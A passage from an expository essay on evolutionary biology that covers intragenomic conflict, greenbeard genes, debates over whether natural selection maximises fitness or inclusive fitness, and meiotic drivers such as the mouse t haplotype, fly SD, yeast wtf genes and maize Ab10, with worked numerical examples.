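The probability matters even though the individual in the example is male, because the gene has the same effect in both sexes and selection on it depends on the average result over all the bodies that contain copies. If both genes affected only males, m would be 1 for each, both would gain whenever B exceeded C, and the conflict would disappear. Situation conflict therefore depends on which cues affect a gene's activity, as well as on where the gene is.

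### Where greenbeard genes fit

Hamilton imagined a gene that gives its carrier a visible mark and also causes the carrier to help anyone else with the mark. Dawkins later suggested a green beard as the mark, which is why such genes are called greenbeards. Gardner explains in *The greenbeard effect* that such a gene can spread even if the helper and the recipient share no recent ancestor, because a recipient with the mark probably carries the gene too.

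Biologists have found a few real greenbeards, mostly in microbes. In brewer's yeast, a gene called FLO1 makes cells clump with other cells that have it. Greenbeards can also cause harm: in the fire ant *Solenopsis invicta*, workers that carry a variant of the gene Gp-9 kill queens that lack the variant. Greenbeards are probably rare because cheats can exploit them. If the mark and the behaviour come from separate pieces of DNA, recombination produces "falsebeards", which have the mark and receive help but give none, and these can replace the true greenbeards.

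A greenbeard spends the body's resources on strangers who share few of the body's other genes, so it may conflict with those genes, which could save the resources by silencing it. But an animal that loses its green beard also loses the help that other bearded animals would have given it. Gardner and West (2010) concluded that greenbeards are not "intragenomic outlaws". A year later, however, Biernaskie, West and Gardner found in *Are greenbeards intragenomic outlaws?* that different genes influencing a greenbeard trait can conflict.

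Such a conflict can arise when neighbours are close kin. Suppose a bearded animal could give up one offspring so that a full brother without the beard would have three more. The brother has no copy of the greenbeard gene, so the net effect on that gene is −1. Each of the helper's other genes has a one-half chance of being in the brother, so the net effect on them is −1 + 3/2 = +0.5. Selection favours greenbeard genes that withhold the help and other genes that restore it.

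Gardner and Ubeda classify the greenbeard case as situation conflict. A greenbeard gene is more likely than a gene elsewhere in the genome to have bearded neighbours, so the same behaviour has different expected effects for the two genes. One could also describe this as a difference in relatedness at the greenbeard's own locus, and Gardner uses that language to explain how greenbeards spread. The same genes gain under either description, so the boundary between kinds of conflict depends partly on which description one uses.

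### Why earlier definitions failed

Most earlier definitions left out conflicts that biologists already recognised. Cosmides and Tooby divided the genome by route of inheritance, which puts all autosomal genes into one set and so excludes conflict between genes inherited from the mother and those inherited from the father. Definitions by John Werren and William Rice have the same gap. Grafen allowed for genes with different objectives within an organism, but his assumption of fair inheritance ruled out meiotic drive.

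The philosopher Samir Okasha counted a gene as in conflict with others in the same organism only if it gains an advantage over them without increasing the organism's fitness. This criterion covers drive, but it misses conflicts in which all the genes have fair chances of transmission and differ only in how much help to a relative they are selected to produce. Patten and colleagues also report that some selfish elements do not fit a division between selection within organisms and selection between them.

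Laurence Hurst and his colleagues' widely used 1996 definition of conflict is too broad. By their definition, there is a conflict when the spread of one gene creates the conditions for another gene with the opposite effect to spread. Suppose that the best body length for every gene is 10 centimetres and the average is 8. A mutation that raises the average to 11 will spread, because 11 is closer to 10 than 8 is. A mutation at another locus that takes off a centimetre will then spread too. This meets the definition, but the same length is best for all the genes, and the second mutation only corrects the first one's overshoot.

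Gardner and Ubeda avoid both errors by comparing the best trait values directly. Their comparison also suggests where to expect conflict. Autosomal genes that act the same way whichever parent they came from make up most of the genome, and they have little scope for conflict with one another. The X chromosome, however, can be in origin, destination and situation conflict with the rest of the genome at once. So the theory that assigns objectives to genes also gives a reason to expect most of an organism's genes to share an objective.

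### The objection that genes want nothing

The population geneticist Brian Charlesworth praised *Genes in Conflict* but complained that its language was "surprisingly anthropomorphic". He wrote that genes do not want anything and that evolution is only a change in the frequencies of genetic variants. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith calls thinking in terms of agents a trap. He says it is useful in some settings but tends to mislead people about foundations. Lucy Sullivan, a harsher critic, attributed the gene's-eye view to an "Oxford school of biological science fiction".

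When the philosopher Mary Midgley attacked *The Selfish Gene*, Dawkins replied that she had misunderstood how biologists use language. A selected objective does not require a mind. Someone who rejects objectives for genes because DNA has no wishes should reject them for organisms for the same reason, so this part of the objection does not support the single-objective view.

The more serious worry is that talk of objectives produces wrong predictions. Ågren and Patten give an example from the X chromosome. Since an X spends two thirds of its time in females, one might expect it to accumulate variants that help females at the expense of males. Patten modelled the genetics and found that variants helping males spread more easily. In his model, a male gets the full benefit of a variant from his single X, while a female needs two copies for the same benefit. A later model by Steven Frank and Patten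 changed that assumption and could produce a bias towards females. Knowing which trait values would suit the X was therefore not enough to predict which would evolve.

With imprinting, by contrast, Haig identified the source of the pressure by asking what a gene would gain from each parent's side of the family. Models of allele frequencies later confirmed that the pressure exists, but they needed such narrow assumptions about family structure that its cause was hard to see. Ågren and Patten therefore recommend "licensed anthropomorphizing", a term they take from Grafen. Biologists may ask what they would do if they were a gene on the X chromosome, provided that they then build a mathematical model to check whether that behavior would evolve.

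Treating genes as having objectives does not imply that every conflict between them is important. Chloroplasts, the parts of plant cells that carry out photosynthesis, have their own genes and, like mitochondria, usually come from one parent. The same argument from inheritance therefore predicts conflict between their genes and those in the nucleus, but Ågren and Patten note that such conflicts seem to be extremely rare.

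## The view that natural selection has no objective

Many population geneticists, who study how gene variants change in frequency, have thought since the 1960s that natural selection might not maximise anything, even if all the genes in a body gained from the same outcomes. Some philosophers of biology agree. In their view, conflict between genes is only one reason to doubt that organisms have a selected objective, and the other reasons apply even when every gene obeys Mendel's rules.

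These critics reject a picture of selection that the American geneticist Sewall Wright proposed in 1932. He imagined a landscape in which each place is a possible genetic make-up of a population and the height of the ground is the population's average fitness. Selection pushes the population uphill until it reaches a peak. Birch explains in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* (2016) that the picture is accurate for some simple models. In these models, selection acts on a single locus through differences in survival, mating is random, and an individual's fitness does not depend on how common each variant is. If any of these assumptions does not hold, average fitness may fall.

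### Moran's result

In 1964 the statistician Patrick Moran studied selection on two loci at once. Deakin (1973), in *The Effect of Epistasis in the Standard Two-Locus Model*, lists three negative results that Moran proved: average fitness does not depend only on how common each allele is, a population generally settles at points other than peaks of average fitness, and average fitness can fall from one generation to the next.

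In a simplified example, an alga has one copy of each gene. One locus has alleles A and a, and another, on a different chromosome, has alleles B and b. A works well with B, and a with b. The chance of surviving to breed is 60% for AB, 40% for ab and 10% for the mismatched types Ab and aB. At the start, half the population is AB and half is ab, so average survival is 50%.

Of every 100 algae, 30 AB and 20 ab survive, so AB makes up 60% of the parents. If they pair at random, 36% of pairs are both AB, 16% are both ab, and 48% are mixed. Offspring of a mixed pair get each gene from either parent with equal chance, so a quarter of them are of each type. The next generation is therefore 48% AB, 28% ab and 24% mismatched, and its average survival is

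(0.48 × 60%) + (0.28 × 40%) + (0.24 × 10%) = 42.4%

Selection has raised the frequencies of both A and B from 50% to 60% because their carriers survived more often, yet the population survives less well than before. Inheritance was fair throughout. Survival fell because sex separates alleles that work well together. If the two loci were so close on one chromosome that they were always inherited together, average survival would have risen to 52%.

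The example also shows why a landscape is the wrong picture. At the start, A and B each have a frequency of 50%, and average survival is 50%. If the frequencies were the same but all four types were equally common, average survival would be 30%. The same allele frequencies can therefore give different average survival, so they don't determine a single height on the landscape. This population recovers because AB eventually takes over, but in Moran's model a population can settle permanently far from any peak.

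### When fitness depends on what others do

When individuals affect each other's reproduction, a variant at a single locus can spread even though it lowers average reproduction. Lehmann and Rousset (2014) work out when this happens in *Fitness, inclusive fitness, and optimization*. Suppose a plant normally makes 10 seeds, and a variant for extra roots gains its carrier 2 seeds but takes water from a neighbour, which then makes 5 fewer. If neighbours have a relatedness of 1/4, Hamilton's rule gives 2 − (1/4 × 5) = +0.75, so the variant spreads. Once every plant has the extra roots, each gains 2 seeds and loses 5, so it makes only 7.

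Conflict within the genome plays no part in this, because all the plant's ordinary genes have the same relatedness to its neighbour. Hamilton's stripping leaves out the seeds that a plant loses to its neighbour's roots, so a carrier's inclusive fitness rises from 10 to 10 + 2 − 1.25 = 10.75. Average inclusive fitness can therefore rise while the number of seeds falls by 30%. Lehmann and Rousset prefer to call the rising quantity "fecundity as-if", because it tracks which variant spreads and does not count anyone's offspring.

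Selection can also favor different strategies in turn. Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively reported in 1996 that male side-blotched lizards follow one of three mating strategies. Aggressive males take territory from males that guard their mates, sneaky males slip past the aggressive ones, and guarding males keep the sneaky ones out. Each strategy spreads when the one it beats is common, so none stays the best for long.

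### Four meanings of "maximising fitness"

Birch argues that "selection maximises fitness" can mean four things. The fitness may be the population's average or each individual's, and the claim may be about where evolution stops or the direction in which it moves.

| Claim | Case against it |
|---|---|
| A population is at a stable resting point exactly when its average fitness is highest | Plants with extra roots stay at 7 seeds each, although all of them once made 10 |
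| Selection reliably raises average fitness | The algae's average survival falls from 50% to 42.4% |
| A population is at a stable resting point exactly when every individual has the best available traits | The sickle-cell allele persists, although it causes anaemia in people with two copies |
| Selection reliably moves a population towards the state in which every individual has the best available traits | The lizards' three strategies replace one another in a cycle |

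None of these claims follows from another. In a simple model of the sickle-cell case, 80% of people without the allele survive, everyone with one copy survives and nobody with two copies does. The allele settles at one sixth of all copies of the gene, where average survival, and so average fitness, is 83.3%, the highest that any frequency gives. Even so, about 3% of people are born with two copies and die.

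The plants are in the opposite position. Each plant is doing the best it can in the circumstances, because giving up its extra roots while its neighbours kept theirs would lower its inclusive fitness. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no individual can do better by changing alone. Yet the average plant makes three fewer seeds than its ancestors did.

The biologist Peter Hammerstein defended the idea that individuals end up with the best available traits by comparing evolution to a streetcar. Genetic details may hold a population at several temporary stops, but at the final stop each individual does the best it can given what the others do. On this account the sickle-cell balance is temporary, because a mutation that protected against malaria without causing anaemia would break it. Birch accepts that final stops exist but doubts that theory alone can show that populations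 reach them, since the right mutations have to arise before the environment changes.

### What Grafen's four links establish

Grafen's links between Price's equation and an optimisation programme are the most ambitious defence of the claims about individuals. Birch accepts the mathematics but disputes what follows from it. His main objection concerns what counts as an equilibrium.

If everyone in a population has exactly one copy of the sickle-cell allele, they are all protected from malaria and free of anaemia. Selection has no differences to act on and no better trait is available, so in Grafen's terms the population has no scope for selection and no potential for it. But if these people mate at random, a quarter of their children will have two copies, half will have one and a quarter will have none, and selection will start at once.

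The usual sickle-cell balance has stable gene frequencies but fails Grafen's test, because selection would favour protection from malaria without anaemia if it appeared. Having no scope or potential for selection is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a stable equilibrium. Birch concludes that the links establish only that, without mutation or meiotic drive, a population has neither scope nor potential for selection exactly when all its members have the best available traits. In a later essay, Birch is more sympathetic and says that Grafen may have defined a different kind of equilibrium. Whether real populations tend to reach it remains an open question.

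Grafen's links that concern change do not settle whether natural selection has an objective. Birch points out that they also hold when strategies replace one another in a cycle, because each strategy still spreads by reproducing better than its rivals. Grafen wrote in 2014 that the awkward cases may "call into question the meaning and value of the links", but in the same article he claimed "a very general expectation of something close to fitness maximization". Birch thinks this claim goes too far.

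Fisher's theorem does not close the gap either. On Grafen's reading, selection is responsible for only part of the change in average fitness, the part that would occur if each allele's average effect on fitness stayed the same while its frequency changed. Birch objects that selection itself alters those effects. The plants lost seeds because selection made extra roots common, so it would be odd to attribute the loss to something else.

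The philosopher Samir Okasha suggested revising the claim to say that selection raises average fitness in a constant environment, where the environment includes the population's other genes. Birch replies that selection cannot act without changing gene frequencies, so when genes affect each other's fitness, the revised claim describes a situation that never occurs.

Some of this also applies to the view that genes have objectives. Gardner and Welch deal with frequency dependence by treating the population's current make-up as part of each gene's environment. A gene then has a best trait value only while the population stays the same. We can still calculate which of two genes in a body would gain from a change, but this does not give either gene a fixed goal that evolution approaches.

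### Whether an individual has an inclusive fitness

Other critics doubt that individuals have an inclusive fitness. The dispute became heated when Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson (2010) argued in *The evolution of eusociality* that inclusive fitness theory had contributed little to explaining insect societies. The next year, more than 130 biologists signed a reply in *Nature* saying that the critics had misunderstood the theory.

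The mathematical objection is the difficulty that Levin and Grafen accepted, which arises when the effects of social acts are not additive. Allen, Nowak and Wilson (2013), in *Limitations of inclusive fitness*, give the example of a queen who can reproduce only if groups of specialised workers act together. Suppose she raises 100 daughters if she has both foragers and guards, and none if she lacks either. If each group is credited with the daughters that would be lost without it, the credits total 200, but only 100 daughters exist.

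Hamilton's definition of inclusive fitness leaves out the part of an individual's reproductive success that is due to others. Allen and Nowak (2016) conclude, in *There is no inclusive fitness at the level of the individual*, that inclusive fitness does not exist for most evolutionary processes, because there is no correct way to separate that part from the rest. They cite six publications, some by supporters of the theory, for the point that selection does not in general lead organisms to maximise inclusive fitness.

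The disagreement is partly about which version of Hamilton's rule is at stake. In *Kin Selection and Its Critics*, Birch and Okasha (2015) distinguish a general version that is always true, an approximate version that assumes weak selection, and a special version that needs further restrictive assumptions. Refuting the special version does not refute the general one. But the general version describes which variants spread, and its truth does not show that any individual maximises anything.

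Lehmann and Rousset (2020), in *When Do Individuals Maximize Their Inclusive Fitness?*, accept much of the criticism of the idea that individuals maximise their inclusive fitness, but defend part of it. An animal's relatedness to its neighbours depends on how its ancestors bred and moved, which the animal cannot control. A strongly selected variant can also change this relatedness as it spreads. In general, then, inclusive fitness is a property of the average carrier of an allele. But if selection is weak, the variant hardly affects relatedness, so relatedness can be treated as fixed. They prove that each individual then looks as if it were maximising its own inclusive fitness, if no mutant can invade the population.

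Even when individuals look as if they are maximising something, it may not be a familiar quantity. In their 2014 paper, Lehmann and Rousset analyse a model in which an individual sacrifices itself with probability z. If a is the strength of the benefit from a neighbour's sacrifice, reproduction is proportional to (1 − z)(1 + az′), where z′ is the neighbour's probability. With a relatedness of 1/2 and a equal to 4, evolution by small steps stops when z is 1/6. At that point individuals look as if they were maximising

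ln(1 − z) + ½ ln(1 + 4z)

Neither term is a count of anyone's offspring. The population also stops well short of z = 3/8, where average reproduction would be highest. *Does evolution lead to maximizing behavior?* (Lehmann, Alger and Weibull, 2015) reports a similar result for social life in groups, where individuals appear to maximise a weighted average of individual fitness that differs from inclusive fitness.

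Exchanges since 2024 have mostly been about which measure to use. Fromhage (2024) argued for using the folk definition of inclusive fitness to judge when a trait has improved. *Natural selection at multiple scales* (2024) favours a method that follows how each recipient passes on its own genes, because this method can handle several kinds of actor at once and needs fewer special assumptions. The paper concedes that inclusive fitness may be easier to grasp, since it assigns all the consequences of an act to the actor. Van Veelen's broader version of Hamilton's rule is still a rule about the spread of variants.

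*Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (2026) raises a different problem. Standard methods for estimating the effect of a treatment assume that one patient's result does not depend on whether another patient got the drug. Inclusive fitness breaks this assumption because a mutation in one animal can change another's inclusive fitness. Any fitness that depends on frequency breaks it too. The paper adds that laboratory studies of evolution increasingly find that the advantage of a beneficial mutation changes with how common it is, so frequency dependence is not just a theoretical concern.

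### Competing definitions of fitness

The claim that selection maximises fitness is incomplete without a definition of fitness. Smith, Doulcier and colleagues, in *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*, distinguish the short-term rates that go into a model, such as births and deaths, from the longer-term measures calculated from those rates. The organism that does best on one longer-term measure may not do best on another.

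Two common measures of fitness are the number of offspring per lifetime, which is the birth rate divided by the death rate, and the growth rate of a lineage, which is the birth rate minus the death rate. Suppose a slow-living type has 0.3 births and 0.1 deaths per individual per year, and a fast-living type has 0.8 and 0.4. The slow type leaves more offspring per lifetime, three compared with two, but the fast lineage grows at a higher rate, 0.4 a year compared with 0.2. If a storm has emptied the habitat, ten years of unchecked growth would multiply the slow type about 7 times and the fast type about 55 times. In a crowded habitat, which measure better predicts which type can invade depends on the stage of life at which crowding does harm.

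Chance makes the measures differ further. Smith and colleagues simulate a plant whose seeds can either sprout or wait in the soil. In one year out of twenty, a drought leaves every sprouted plant without seeds. A lineage's expected long-run growth is highest when most of its seeds sprout each year. But it is most likely to survive its early years, when it has few members, if a much smaller share sprout, because quick sprouting makes its numbers fluctuate more. When the simulation included chance deaths and births, the plants evolved to sprout less often than the growth-rate measure predicted. Smith and colleagues chose very small populations, of about 25 to 80 plants, to exaggerate this effect, so it would be weaker in larger populations.

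Sometimes "which type is fitter?" has no useful answer. Two types can persist together indefinitely if each does well when rare, and then we can learn little about selection from the chance that either takes over. Smith and colleagues treat fitness as a way of describing what selection does, and do not claim that evolution maximises any of their measures. Kaj Sotala also treats fitness this way, and has used a version of this point in the debate about AI.

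### No exact objective and no useful approximation

The critics have good reason to say that natural selection doesn't maximise any one quantity exactly in every setting, but that doesn't make it a mistake to treat animals as maximisers. Lehmann and Rousset compare weak selection to Newtonian mechanics, an approximation that was good enough to land people on the moon. They say the assumption that individuals maximise inclusive fitness has led to distinctive predictions about sex ratios, family conflict and inbreeding.

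Andrew Bourke reviewed field studies that had estimated rb − c for social behaviour and found only a weak tendency for it to be positive. Lehmann and Rousset argue that this need not count against Hamilton's theory, because values near zero are expected if populations are already close to an evolutionary equilibrium. The same values could also come from noisy measurements of behaviour that makes little difference to fitness, so they don't show that animals are near an optimum.

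Birch proposes a more modest use for the idea. Grafen used the term "phenotypic gambit" for the bet that biologists can explain a trait's evolution without knowing the genes behind it. If the gambit's purpose is to suggest hypotheses, it doesn't need a universal law of maximisation to justify it. When a trait turns out to be close to the best available, biologists can ask what was special about its history, such as steady selection over a long period or a genetic system that let the trait change freely.

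An approximation of this kind can hold in many settings despite Moran's result and frequency dependence. But weak selection does not remove conflict between genes. A male's X-linked and autosomal genes differ in their relatedness to his maternal half-siblings, however small a variant's effect. How well a single objective describes him depends on how much genes with unusual relatedness or unfair inheritance influence his traits.

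## How much cheating in inheritance disturbs the organism

Selfish genetic elements differ in how much they threaten the idea of a single objective. Patten and colleagues divide them into transmission distorters and trait distorters. A transmission distorter spreads by getting into more than its fair share of eggs, sperm or offspring, and can do so without otherwise changing the body. A trait distorter spreads by changing the body or its behaviour, for example by shifting the sex ratio towards the sex that passes it on. If it succeeds, the trait moves away from the value that suits the other genes. A transmission distorter may badly harm its carrier without benefiting from any change in the carrier's traits.

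Transmission distorters include meiotic drivers, which bias the making of eggs, sperm or spores, and elements that copy themselves into new places in the genome. Biologists have measured several closely enough to ask whether they shift the organism's objective or only make it worse at reproducing.

### Killing rival sperm and spores

Some male house mice have one copy of the *t* haplotype, a block of linked genes that covers about a third of chromosome 17. Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues (2026), in *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive*, describe how it spreads. Genes in the block act early in the making of sperm, while bridges still connect the developing cells, so the products of these genes reach all the sperm and disturb a protein that controls the beating of the tail. The *t* also contains the gene for an altered version of that protein, which the cells make late and which stays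 inside the sperm that carry the *t*. This version partly restores their swimming, while the other sperm swim badly.

The fruit-fly driver SD interferes with the packing of DNA. It includes a shortened extra copy of a gene whose protein helps move material in and out of the cell nucleus. The shortened protein disables sperm whose second chromosome has a long run of a repeated sequence called *Responder*. Chromosomes with more than about 100 repeats are vulnerable, according to Chang, Handler and colleagues (2025), in *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter*. SD chromosomes have about 20.

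If an SD chromosome swapped segments with an ordinary one, it could pick up the long run of repeats and destroy itself. Many SD chromosomes have a flipped stretch of DNA, which rarely swaps segments with an ordinary one. But this also makes it hard for selection to remove harmful mutations from the stretch. Navarro-Dominguez, Chang and colleagues (2022) found in *Epistatic selection on a selfish Segregation Distorter supergene* that the main African version of SD has accumulated lethal mutations and extra pieces of mobile DNA. Most flies with two copies of the same SD chromosome die.

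In fission yeast, a single gene can cheat inheritance on its own. When two yeast cells mate and only one has a driver from the *wtf* family, two of the four resulting spores inherit it. The gene makes a poison that reaches all four spores and an antidote that protects only the two with the gene. The antidote moves the poison into storage compartments, and the spores without the antidote die. All the surviving offspring therefore carry the driver even though only one parent had it, as *Diverse mating phenotypes impact the spread of wtf meiotic drivers* explains. The *Spok* genes of another fungus, *Podospora*, also work by poison and antidote.

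### Getting into the egg

Female meiosis in many animals and plants produces four cells, only one of which becomes an egg. A chromosome that reaches the egg more often than its partner gains an advantage without killing anything.

Maize has a well-studied example, an abnormal version of chromosome 10 called Ab10. Hall and Dawe (2017), in *Modeling the Evolution of Female Meiotic Drive in Maize*, explain that the four cells form a row and that the egg comes from a cell at one end. Ab10 has large blocks of repeated DNA, called knobs, and genes for motor proteins that drag the knobs towards the ends of the row. After the cell copies its chromosomes, each consists of two strands. If Ab10 and its partner swap segments between the knobs and the middle of the chromosome, each ends up with one knobbed strand and one ordinary strand. The motors then pull the knobbed strands to the outside, and Ab10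 gets into the egg. This arrangement should arise two thirds of the time. Otherwise Ab10 has an even chance, so its highest possible rate of transmission is

(2/3 × 1) + (1/3 × 1/2) = 5/6, or 83%

Centromeres, the parts of chromosomes that the cell grips when it pulls them apart, can gain in a similar way. In some mice, larger centromeres bind more of the gripping proteins and turn towards the egg's side of the cell. Presgraves and colleagues argue that such competition would explain why centromeres evolve unusually fast although their job never changes. They also report that in humans, chromosomes formed by the fusion of two others reach the egg more than half the time.

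### Copying into new places

Other elements increase their numbers inside the cell. A homing endonuclease is an enzyme that cuts the partner chromosome at the place where its gene would sit. The cell repairs the cut by copying from the chromosome that has the gene, so a parent that inherited one copy can pass it to nearly all its offspring. Ågren and Clark expect such an element to take over a population unless strong selection opposes it. Artificial gene drives for pest control work on the same principle.

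Transposable elements move around the genome by cutting themselves out and reinserting elsewhere, or by making an RNA copy that the cell turns back into DNA. They make up 30–80% of the genome in many animals and plants. Most of their insertions seem to do little harm, though some have caused cancer or haemophilia, and a few have benefited fruit flies and dogs. A harmful insertion also reduces the element's chance of reaching the next generation.

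B chromosomes, the extra chromosomes that Östergren studied in plants, occur in about 15% of species whose cells have nuclei. They accumulate in several ways, such as by entering the egg more than half the time. In the grasshopper *Eyprepocnemis plorans*, researchers have linked them to lower egg production.

### How strong the drivers are

Biologists have measured how often the best-known drivers are transmitted, how much they reduce their carriers' fitness, and how common they are. Much of the mouse evidence comes from *Polyandry blocks gene drive in a wild house mouse population* (Manser, König and Lindholm, 2020), a four-and-a-half-year study of wild mice.

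| Driver | Share of offspring that inherit it from a parent with one copy | Main costs | Frequency in nature | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *t* haplotype, house mouse | About 90% from fathers, 50% from mothers | Embryos with two copies die; fathers do badly in sperm competition | 11.8% of newborns in the population studied | Manser and colleagues |
| SD, fruit fly | Up to 100% from fathers | Two copies are usually lethal; killing sperm lowers male fertility | Under 10% in each population | Chang and colleagues; Navarro-Dominguez and colleagues |
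| *Spok2*, a *Podospora* spore killer | All surviving spores | Half the spores of a mixed cross die | About 87% of *P. anserina* strains | Presgraves and colleagues |
| Ab10, maize | 62–79% through the egg, 50% through pollen | Less viable pollen and fewer seeds, mainly in plants with two copies | 0–33% of chromosomes in natural populations | Hall and Dawe |

These cases may not be typical. Presgraves and colleagues point out that geneticists notice a driver most easily when it has a visible effect, such as a litter of one sex or an ear of maize with too many purple kernels. They are likely to miss a driver that is weak or that every member of the species has.

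### When a driver spreads

Let d be the strength of drive, so that a parent with one copy of the driver passes it to a fraction (1 + d)/2 of its offspring. If d is 0, inheritance is fair, and if d is 1, every offspring gets the driver. A homing endonuclease that copies itself in a fraction d of the cells that make eggs or sperm is also passed on at this rate. Let c be the fraction of its offspring that a carrier loses because of the driver.

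While the driver is rare, almost every copy is in a parent with one copy. An ordinary allele in a parent without the driver reaches half of a full set of offspring, so the driver spreads if

(1 − c)(1 + d)/2 > 1/2

Rearranging gives c < d(1 − c), or c < d/(1 + d). A driver that reaches 90% of offspring has a d of 0.8, so it can spread as long as it reduces its carriers' fitness by less than 0.8/1.8, or about 44%. Without drive, d is 0 and any reduction in fitness would make the allele decline.

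The *t* haplotype and SD drive only in males. If only males lose fitness, the limit stays the same, because copies in females neither gain nor lose. If both sexes lose fitness but the driver gains in only one, the limit falls to d/(2 + d), or about 29% for the same driver. Hall and Dawe derive a more detailed condition for Ab10, with separate fitness losses through pollen, seeds and survival. When they drew these losses and the strength of drive at random, the driver could invade in only about 6% of cases, compared with 86.5% when they kept each loss below 10%.

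A driver's frequency also depends on whether one copy is enough to cause harm. If only individuals with two copies suffer, a rare driver does almost no harm and always spreads in Hall and Dawe's model. Once it is common, many individuals inherit two copies, and the harm to them stops the driver from taking over completely in about 98.5% of cases.

The mouse *t* haplotype is an example. Suppose two thirds of mice have one copy and each mates with a single partner. Then 60% of sperm and a third of eggs carry *t*. A fifth of embryos inherit two copies and die, and two thirds of the survivors have one copy, so the frequency doesn't change. Manser and colleagues' model of single mating therefore predicts that 66% of newborns carry *t*, but they found only 11.8% among 3,126 newborns.

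The discrepancy comes largely from females that mate with several males. At least 47% of the 682 litters had more than one father, and an estimated 61% followed multiple mating once matings that left no offspring are counted. In laboratory trials, a *t* male competing with an ordinary male fathered only 11.3% of the young, about 77% fewer than the half he would father if their sperm were equally good. If a share p of litters involves such competition, his average loss is 0.77p, which exceeds the 44% limit when p is above about 57%. Manser and colleagues' full model puts the threshold at 58%, just below their estimate of actual multiple mating, and predicts that the *t* will eventually disappear from this population. Its frequency did fall during the study. But the uncertainty range for the threshold, 52% to 74%, includes the 61% estimate, so the mating data alone can't establish that the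 *t* will disappear.

### How ecology changes the cost

Killing rival sperm does not make more copies of the driver. Suppose a male would make 100 sperm, half of them with the driver, and the driver kills the rest. The 50 survivors all carry it, the same number of copies as before. If he fathered offspring in proportion to his surviving sperm, the driver would gain nothing. It gains only if he can lose half his sperm and still father more than half as many offspring as he otherwise would.

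Chang and colleagues' flies suggest how close this balance can be. Males with an active SD produced 104 offspring each, whereas males with a suppressor produced 225. Under fair inheritance, about 112 of those 225 would have carried SD, slightly more than the 104 that SD reached by killing sperm. SD must do better somewhere to spread by drive. It may do so in the wild if males there often have sperm to spare, as the mice in Manser and colleagues' study seem to. In that study, *t* males did as well as others when a litter had only one father.

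*The Ecological Theatre of Selfish Elements* (Schenkel, Patten and Ågren, 2026) turns this observation into a general argument. It distinguishes hard selection, in which the deaths that a driver causes reduce its carrier's contribution to the next generation, from soft selection, in which other individuals make up for the deaths. Suppose a mother has ten young, half of which inherit a driver from her, but can feed only five. If deaths are random, on average 2.5 of the survivors carry the driver. If the driver kills the five young without it, all five survivors carry it, and the mother still raises five young. In terms of the condition above, d is 1 and c is 0.

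Schenkel and colleagues apply the argument to three kinds of distorter. One acts in mothers and kills offspring that lack it, another kills rival sperm, and a third, often caused by bacteria in the cells, makes a male's sperm kill the embryos of females without it. For all three, they find that mating systems, compensation for lost young and the division of a population into local groups can weaken the limit that harm to carriers usually sets, so more selfish distorters can evolve. This makes it risky to generalise from the mice, since a species whose females mate once would lack the multiple mating that holds the *t* down. The value of c therefore depends on an animal's way of life as much as on the driver.

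### Why some drivers last for millions of years

Some drivers have lasted more than a million years, which is surprising because a driver should either spread to every member of the species, leaving no rivals, or lose its advantage when other genes suppress it. Estimates of the *t* haplotype's age range from about two million years (Runge, Kokko and Lindholm 2022, *Selfish migrants*) to about three million (*Meiotic drive changes sperm precedence patterns in house mice*). The fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura* has a driving X chromosome, called SR, that is more than a million years old. *Wtf* drivers have existed in fission yeasts for more than 100 million years.

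Drivers persist in different ways. A driver's transmission advantage can balance the harm it does, as seems to happen with Ab10. A driver can also change repeatedly to overcome resistance, or move to new sites where it can start driving again, as *wtf* genes have done. SD persists as a family even though individual versions are replaced. Navarro-Dominguez and colleagues cite two long-term surveys in which one version replaced another within 30 years, and in one of them the overall frequency of SD hardly changed.

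The fly's SR chromosome is harder to explain. SR kills all the Y-bearing sperm of a male that carries it, so he fathers only daughters, and it has spread through laboratory populations until they died out. But in the wild its frequency has kept the same geographical pattern since the 1930s, at about 30% near the border between the United States and Mexico and zero in Canada. Price, Verspoor and Wedell (2019), in *Ancient gene drives*, think undetected suppressors are unlikely, because large surveys in four different decades should have found them. They also doubt that the species cannot evolve suppression, since one of its subspecies has suppressed a younger driver.

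Price and colleagues suggest that SR may have outlasted a series of suppressors, gaining enhancers each time, until it became too complicated for a new mutation to stop. Its flipped stretches contain more than 2,100 genes, which leaves plenty of room for enhancers. But they acknowledge that enhancers should decay once there is no suppressor left to overcome, especially if they reduce fitness.

Balance between competing killers does not solve the problem everywhere either. Some self-fertilising *Caenorhabditis* worms have many drivers that act in mothers and harm offspring that lack them. At some loci both alleles do this, so offspring with two copies of either one suffer. According to *Parental-effect gene-drive elements under partial selfing*, when the worms often fertilise themselves, the more common allele has the advantage and should eliminate the other, even though this pattern of harm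 might seem to preserve both.

Old drivers are a problem for Fromhage and Jennions's claim that mutations elsewhere in the genome weaken harmful genes in the long run. The *t* in mice is a few million years old, yet *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element* reports that males carrying it still transmitted it to 90% of offspring, with no sign that other genes had reduced its strength. A defender can reply that the claim concerns traits, and that the *t* has kept its transmission advantage without reshaping the mouse's other traits.

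### Whether a driver gives the body a second objective

SD benefits from a healthy fly, and other drivers also benefit from a healthy carrier when a trait such as disease resistance affects c but not d. The number of offspring that receive the driver is proportional to (1 − c)(1 + d), and the number that receive a gene on another chromosome is proportional to 1 − c. Both are highest when c is lowest. The same level of resistance is therefore best for the driver and the other genes, even if the driver has already reduced the animal's offspring by a third.

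A driver and the other genes come into conflict where stronger drive does more harm. Suppose a mutation in a driver raises d from 0.6 to 0.8 and c from 5% to 10%. The driver's score rises from 0.95 × 1.6 = 1.52 to 0.90 × 1.8 = 1.62, while the other genes lose about 5% of their transmission. Selection favours this mutation in the driver but would oppose one with the same effects elsewhere in the genome. This is real intragenomic conflict over how the body makes eggs and sperm. Presgraves and colleagues note that genes involved in meiosis and sperm production often evolve quickly, and they argue that repeated drive is one cause, though competition between males can have the same effect. They also expect a new driver to go through a burst of changes, some of which may reduce its harmful side effects.

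Some of the harm benefits none of the organism's genes. When a fly dies because it has two copies of a lethal mutation linked to SD, the SD copies die with it. The mutation makes the fly a poor design for leaving copies of any of its genes, without making it a good design for anything else.

A driver can also change which behaviour is best for the other genes. A female mouse with one copy of the *t* loses about 40% of her litter if she mates only with a male carrier, so she would benefit from taking a second mate. Manser and colleagues found no evidence that females had evolved to mate more often. However, matings between two carriers made up only about 1% of the total, so selection for this behaviour would be weak and any effect would be hard to detect.

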